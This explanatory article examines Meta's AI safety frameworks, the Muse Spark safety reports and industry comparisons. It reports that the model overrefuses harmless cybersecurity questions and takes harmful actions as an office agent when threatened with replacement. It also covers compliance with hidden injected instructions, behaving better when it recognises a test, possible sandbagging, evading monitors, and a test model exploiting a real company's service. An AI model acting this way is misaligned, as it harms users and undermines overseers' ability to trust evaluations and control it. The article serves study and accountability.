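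The difference between Meta's two AI products suggests that the incentive works when Meta needs people's permission. Meta AI appeared inside apps that people already used, so Meta didn't have to win them over before it changed the advertising rules. The Muse agent is useless until people connect their email and calendar, which they can refuse to do, so Meta offered better terms to persuade them. Meta will need their goodwill less once they have connected everything and the agent has two years of memories.

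Competition can also push companies to neglect what customers can't see. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that people who do two jobs but are paid only for the one others can measure will put less effort into the other. Buyers can compare speed, test scores and price (Zuckerberg promised "aggressive pricing" for Muse Spark 1.1), but they can't easily compare how carefully each company protects its records. Four companies racing to release the best agent may therefore all spend less on protection than they would if customers could judge it.

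Meta's planned confidential version of the agent would be the best evidence for Wang's argument. If only the user holds the encryption key, and independent experts can confirm this, people will no longer have to trust the company's advertising policy. Meta would also give up the option of breaking its promise later, when users would find it harder to leave. A company that expects to profit from keeping its word has good reason to release such a version, so repeated delays would count against Wang's argument.

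### National strategies instead of "patchworks"

After making the argument from incentives, Wang called for national strategies instead of "patchworks" of regulation. FinTech BizNews' *Our Vision Is Personal Superintelligence* (2026) also quotes him as saying that trust, transparency and governance "must move as fast as the models themselves". That line is not in the transcript, where he says that the governance around the models "has to keep pace". In that passage, he was talking about Meta's own methods, not laws.

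Inconsistent rules can be wasteful. California requires developers of the most advanced models to report serious safety incidents within 15 days, while New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours. Companies need separate lawyers and forms for each law. If complying costs $500,000 per jurisdiction, a company that operates in 20 of them pays $10 million. Meta can easily afford that, but an Indian startup might not. Inconsistent rules could therefore protect Meta from the small competitors that Wang's own argument depends on.

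But a company can often satisfy several laws by following the strictest. For example, a report filed within 72 hours also meets the 15-day deadline. Nobody yet knows which rules work best for AI, so letting different places try different ones has some value. When Wang spoke, the United States had no comprehensive federal AI law to replace the states' laws, so removing them would have left many people with less protection rather than one consistent rule.

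The WhatsApp cases support both sides. Meta had to deal with three authorities over a single change to its terms. But because Italy could act on its own, it protected its users about six months before the Commission did the same for most other Europeans in June.

It was odd to complain about patchworks of regulation in India, where the government had published guidelines in November 2025 that relied mainly on existing laws and didn't propose a separate AI act. New rules on labelling AI-generated images and videos took effect on 20 February, the day after the speech, but they apply to the whole country. A national strategy also serves a different purpose from regulation. It can set out where to build data centres and whom to train, but it won't determine who pays when an AI agent sends someone's bank balance to a stranger.

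Meta has also opposed some uniform rules. In July 2025 it refused to sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which was meant to give companies a way to comply with a single law across 27 countries. Kaplan said the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the law. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. *The New York Times* reported in February 2026 that Meta was putting $65 million into American state elections to support candidates friendly to the AI industry.

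Since then Meta has accepted some voluntary commitments. In September 2026 it joined the White House accord on AI, along with Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. In November it did not sign the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which was supported by six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. This is weak evidence of irresponsibility, because Google didn't sign either and, according to The Next Web, the text commits signatories to outside testing only "where appropriate" and sets no deadlines.

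The White House accord could support Wang's argument more strongly, because it deals with what users can't see. Reuters reported on 3 December that the six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. An auditor with access to Meta's systems could check whether the agent's conversations are kept separate from its advertising business, and would make it riskier for Meta to hide a flaw. It is unclear whether the auditors will look at such things, because the minimum standards for the companies' internal controls aren't due until 31 January 2027.

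## How does Meta test its models for danger, and what does it publish?

To support his argument from incentives, Wang said that Meta publishes model cards, benchmarks and data, tests its models before release, and monitors their use. He said it was also looking at ways to share more.

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, which covers the first Muse model, is more than 150 pages long. It compares the model with three rivals on dozens of tests, including several on which the Muse model did badly. Such reports were new for Meta in April 2026, so the company began to share more within seven weeks of the speech.

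The claim about data is the weakest. European law requires developers to summarise what they trained a model on. Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) gives the amount of each kind of material only as a range. In July, the AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, scored the summary 72 for transparency but only 48 for usefulness.

Meta tests its models before release, though it gave early versions of Muse Spark to a small share of users after only preliminary assessments. It also tested its assistant, Meta AI, against its rules on violence, child safety and other matters in a range of languages, but left the results out of the report, so an Indian parent can't look up how well the assistant follows those rules in Tamil. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) describes automated systems that monitor live traffic for problems. Only Meta can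 see that traffic, so outsiders can't check for themselves how well the systems work.

### The first safety framework

A safety framework is a developer's published rules on which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it does if a model has them. Meta published its first, the Frontier AI Framework, on 3 February 2025, after promising one at the Seoul summit the year before. The Center for AI Policy's *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* (2025) welcomed Meta's admission that some models may be too dangerous to release as "a refreshing concession" from a company that had campaigned hard for open-source AI, but criticised the document's "omissions and ambiguities".

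The framework covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Its strictest standard applied to models that would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out one of the catastrophes Meta had described. Meta would stop developing such a model until it could make the model less dangerous. If a model gave significant help but fell short of that standard, Meta would not release the model until it had reduced the risk.

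### What changed in April 2026

Meta replaced these rules on 7 April 2026, the day before it released Muse Spark. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* includes a log of the changes, which makes it easy to compare the two versions:

| Risk before safeguards | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Stop | Develop with mitigations |
| High | Do not release | Deploy with mitigations |
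| Moderate or lower | Release | Deploy |

Meta softened its labels but made its main standard stricter. It now asks whether a model could "substantially contribute" to a catastrophe, rather than whether it would uniquely enable one. Suppose a model could cut the time a skilled team needs to make a nerve agent from a year to two months. The model doesn't uniquely enable the attack, because the team could have managed without it, but it clearly contributes. More models will therefore be rated high or critical under the new rules.

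A high rating has much the same effect as before, since the 2025 version also let Meta release a model once it had reduced the risk. The change matters more for models rated critical. The old default was to stop developing them, but Meta may now continue if it judges the catastrophic risks to be "within acceptable levels". It must also protect their weights from theft, but only as far as is "commercially practicable".

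The new framework describes the dangers in more detail. On biology and chemistry, Meta asks whether a model would help unskilled people make known weapons, or skilled groups make more dangerous ones. On cybersecurity, it looks at attacks on whole company networks, scams on a huge scale, and finding flaws in popular software that would take a team of experts a month to find.

It also adds loss of control, meaning that people can no longer direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI and can't regain that ability. Loss of control is hard to test for directly, so Meta tests whether a model could defeat two of the safeguards against it: safety tests before release and monitoring afterwards. Meta examines a model more closely if it passes a checkpoint, such as consistently finishing software tasks that take a professional two hours, or doing a hidden second job without doing the first one noticeably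 worse.

Some of Meta's minimum standards are low. For example, its assistant must refuse or safely answer at least 80% of the questions in BioTIER, a test about biological weapons, but only 40% when the questioner uses common tricks to get around the safeguards. Meta says it may raise these minimums for more capable models.

The framework covers only sudden or irreversible catastrophes. Meta leaves harms that build up gradually to other internal processes, so the framework wouldn't stop the release of an agent that made its users dependent on it or leaked their messages. Meta lists the gradual loss of human oversight as a possible catastrophe, but only for further research, because it doesn't yet know how to measure it.

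### Who decides?

Under the April framework, Wang, as Chief AI Officer, sets a model's risk level together with Meta's Director of Alignment and Risk, whom he supervises. Releases need Wang's approval. Employees can report violations anonymously, and Meta promises not to retaliate, but the reports go to Wang and the director as well as to an internal governance team.

Wang's job is to produce models that catch up with those of Meta's competitors, so he has a reason to want each one released. Meta's board oversees compliance in general, and in August Zuckerberg gave its independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for releases. That should make it harder for Wang to relax the criteria, though someone still has to judge whether a particular model meets them.

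### Muse Spark before and after safeguards

Meta rated Muse Spark "high risk" for chemical and biological weapons before it added safeguards. The model did substantially better than human experts on some tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. Meta had not shown that Muse Spark would help someone build a weapon, but it couldn't rule this out, which was enough for a "high risk" rating under its rules.

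Meta then trained the model to refuse dangerous questions, added filters around it, and set up systems to detect people who keep trying. With these safeguards in place, Meta AI refused 98% of the BioTIER questions, and Meta lowered its rating to "moderate or lower". At that rate, someone who asked 50 such questions would get about one answer, so it matters that Meta can also detect repeated attempts. Meta keeps the details of its detection systems secret to avoid helping people evade them.

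The safeguards make Meta AI refuse more harmless questions. In its quick default mode, it refused 30% of harmless questions about cybersecurity, compared with 11% for the model on its own.

They also help to explain why Meta has not released Muse Spark's weights, although it hoped to. Filters and monitoring work only while the model runs on Meta's computers, and anyone who downloads a model can train it to stop refusing harmful requests. Meta didn't test what would happen if someone did that to Muse Spark, because it assumed users would not have the weights.

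Meta rated the cybersecurity risk moderate or lower mainly because Muse Spark was not very good at hacking. It solved 65% of the challenges in Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, compared with 93% for Claude Opus 4.6. Muse Spark also solved none of ten scenarios that were more realistic.

Meta's comparison of the models' behaviour gives a mixed picture:

| Test (%) | Muse Spark | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
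|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses questions about biological weapons | 98.0 | 75.4 | 95.4 | 59.2 |
| Stays honest under pressure | 89.1 | 90.3 | 83.4 | 44.1 |
| Gives in to a persistent attacker over a long chat | 44.6 | 37.6 | 31.7 | 81.7 |
| Follows instructions hidden in its material | 11.7 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 3.0 |
| Reveals personal details where they don't belong | 78.3 | 5.1 | 82.9 | 24.9 |
| Takes harmful actions as an office agent | 47.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 51.4 |

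The comparison in the first row favors Meta because the company tested its own finished product, including its filters, but tested its rivals' models through their developer services, which leave out any extra safeguards in the rivals' apps.

The last three rows matter most for a personal agent, and Muse Spark did badly on all of them. The privacy score is a worst-case measure, the share of personal details that the model disclosed in at least one inappropriate setting. The last test gives the model a role, such as managing a fictional company's email, and a reason to do harm, such as the news that it will be replaced. In its framework, Meta suggests a limit of 50% on this test for models that have passed a loss-of-control checkpoint. Muse Spark would have been 2.3 points under that limit, while two of its three rivals did nothing harmful.

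Meta answered that these results didn't apply to the product it was releasing, because Meta AI could not yet act through people's email and other accounts. That was a fair answer in April, but five months later Meta launched the Muse agent, which can act through those accounts. By then Meta had newer models and had built the Sentinel to check the agent's actions. It had also promised further reports if it used Muse Spark in substantially different ways.

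### The model that noticed it was being tested

Meta asked Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, to examine Muse Spark before its release. Apollo found that Muse Spark recognised it was being tested at a higher rate than any model Apollo had seen before. This recognition, called evaluation awareness, can make good test results misleading.

Suppose an agent misuses its access in 10% of real tasks but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises half of the tests, its developer will measure a misuse rate of 5%. If it recognises 95% of them, the developer will measure 0.5%. The agent seems ten times as safe in the second case, although it misuses its access in real tasks just as often.

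A model may also behave worse in a test than it would in real use, because it takes an unlikely story about blackmail for fiction. So Muse Spark's 47.7% on the office test could be too high or too low.

In its own checks, Meta found that Muse Spark expressed suspicion that it was being tested in 19.8% of samples from publicly available benchmarks, but in only 2.0% of samples from Meta's internal ones. One likely reason is that its training data included information about the public tests. These figures are minimums because they count only suspicion that appeared in the model's output.

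Meta then checked whether this awareness changed the model's behavior, and found evidence that it did in 3 of 20 evaluations. Those were mostly outside tests with public materials, and none measured dangerous abilities or affected the decision to release the model.

Anthropic investigated this more directly in 2025. It located the internal activity that accompanied Claude Sonnet 4.5's recognition of tests and suppressed it. The model then misbehaved somewhat more often, which suggested that some of its good behaviour had depended on recognising that it was being tested. Only the developer, or someone it trusts with access to the model's internals, can run this experiment.

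Meta released Muse Spark anyway because it concluded that the model could not cause a loss of control, even if some of its good behaviour was for show. Meta based this on three findings. The model almost never mentioned being tested during the internal evaluations of dangerous abilities, there was too little evidence that it was deliberately underperforming on them, and it struggled to pursue a hidden goal without doing its main job worse.

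That reasoning is sound for a weak model but becomes less reassuring as Meta's models improve. Meta admits that a sufficiently sophisticated model could adjust its answers to make the whole evaluation look credible, and that watching its behaviour can't rule this out. If Meta can no longer argue that a model is incapable of serious harm, it will have to show that the model is well behaved, and evaluation awareness weakens that kind of evidence most.

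### Muse Wonder and the report to follow

Under the April framework, Meta promises to publish a safety report for each major new model "in a timely manner in connection with the deployment". The report on Muse Spark is dated 28 April, 20 days after the release. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) is dated 9 July, the same day as that model's release. Before safeguards, version 1.1 again reached "high risk", though not for loss of control. Meta's separate *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* covers the mode in which several agents think at once, and gives it the same risk ratings as the ordinary model.

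Muse Wonder came out on 12 October with a model card, but Meta said only that a full report with more safety evaluations would come "soon". Developers could build products with the model from the first day, before they could read that report. *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* (2026) also says that Meta trains, evaluates and releases its most capable models under the new Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework, the company's third name for its safety rules in 20 months.

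At the launch, Meta said it had trained Muse Wonder not to share private information without permission, to refuse harmful requests, and to help programmers find security flaws in their own code. Those claims describe the model's training, and Muse Spark's results show why people need test scores too. If Muse Wonder scored close to GPT-5.4's 5% on the same privacy test, that would be good evidence that its privacy training had worked.

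The evidence on loss of control matters even more. Muse Wonder did very well on tests of long programming jobs, so it may well have gone past the April framework's two-hour checkpoint. Meta would then need to examine more closely whether the model can recognise tests and evade monitoring, and could not simply rely on the model's lack of skill, as it did with Muse Spark.

### What outsiders found

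Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills, broadly agreed with Meta about the first Muse Spark. Help Net Security's *Meta’s Muse Spark takes AI a step closer to personal superintelligence* reports that Irregular found the model could use individual attack techniques but couldn't combine them into a complete operation. Irregular concluded that, at that stage, the model didn't significantly change the threat from hackers.

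The AI Incident Database, a public collection of harm and near-harm involving AI, has an August entry about a later test that Meta ran with Irregular. Because of a mistake in setting up the test environment, a Meta model, listed in the entry as Muse Spark 1.1, reportedly got access to the internet and exploited a security flaw in another company's real service. The model may simply have continued the exercise it had been given, without any intention to escape, but the test should not have given it the opportunity to attack a real company.

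Meta also uses tests that others designed. UMIACS's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta’s New Multimodal AI Model* (2026) describes how Meta used PropensityBench to test Muse Spark under simulated working pressure. The University of Maryland and Scale AI developed the benchmark, and Meta owns nearly half of Scale AI, so the benchmark is not entirely independent of Meta.

The best-known outside grades come from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of AI. For its AI Safety Index, a panel of experts grades companies on things like risk assessment, governance and planning for superintelligence. In the December 2025 edition, the latest when Wang spoke in Delhi, Meta got a D, Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+, and Google DeepMind got a C. The panel graded Meta before the company published its April framework or any Muse safety report, so the D is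 a better guide to Meta's practice in February, when Wang was asking people to trust the company, than to its later practice.

Some of the April changes covered subjects in the index. Meta added coverage of loss of control, named the people responsible for decisions and described protections for whistleblowers. It also disclosed its poor results on hidden instructions, and said it was training its models against automated attacks and building more defences around them. Its public summary, *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI*, was more positive than the report. The summary said the results "demonstrate strong safeguards across all the risk categories we measured" and did not mention the weaknesses against persistent attackers and hidden instructions.

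### Compared with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google

Meta's written policy is fairly ordinary. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the 2025 policies of twelve developers, including all four of these companies, and finds the same basic parts, such as thresholds at which a dangerous ability requires new protections. Anthropic tightened its safeguards in May 2025 because it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help people make weapons, and OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent that July. Meta used the same reasoning for Muse Spark nine months later.

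Like Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI leave the decision to insiders. Anthropic's 2025 policy gives it to the chief executive and another senior employee, while OpenAI's leadership decides on the advice of an internal safety group. OpenAI, like Meta, has also left itself some flexibility, since its policy allows it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

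Meta has been less consistent about publication. Anthropic and OpenAI usually release a long safety report with each major model, though OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without one in 2025. Google took about three weeks to publish a model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro that year, and members of the British Parliament accused it of breaking its promises. Meta took about as long to publish its report on Muse Spark. OpenAI and Anthropic have also published detailed descriptions of how they want their models to behave. Meta tested Muse Spark against an internal description of this kind, and promised in April to publish one for each of its most advanced models.

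In Meta's own figures, the models differ most clearly in how they behave as agents. Muse Spark was about as honest as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, but much easier to hijack with hidden instructions and far more likely to do harm in the office test. On those two measures, its results were closer to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro's. Meta had caught up with its rivals faster in safety reporting than in the safety of its first Muse model as an agent.
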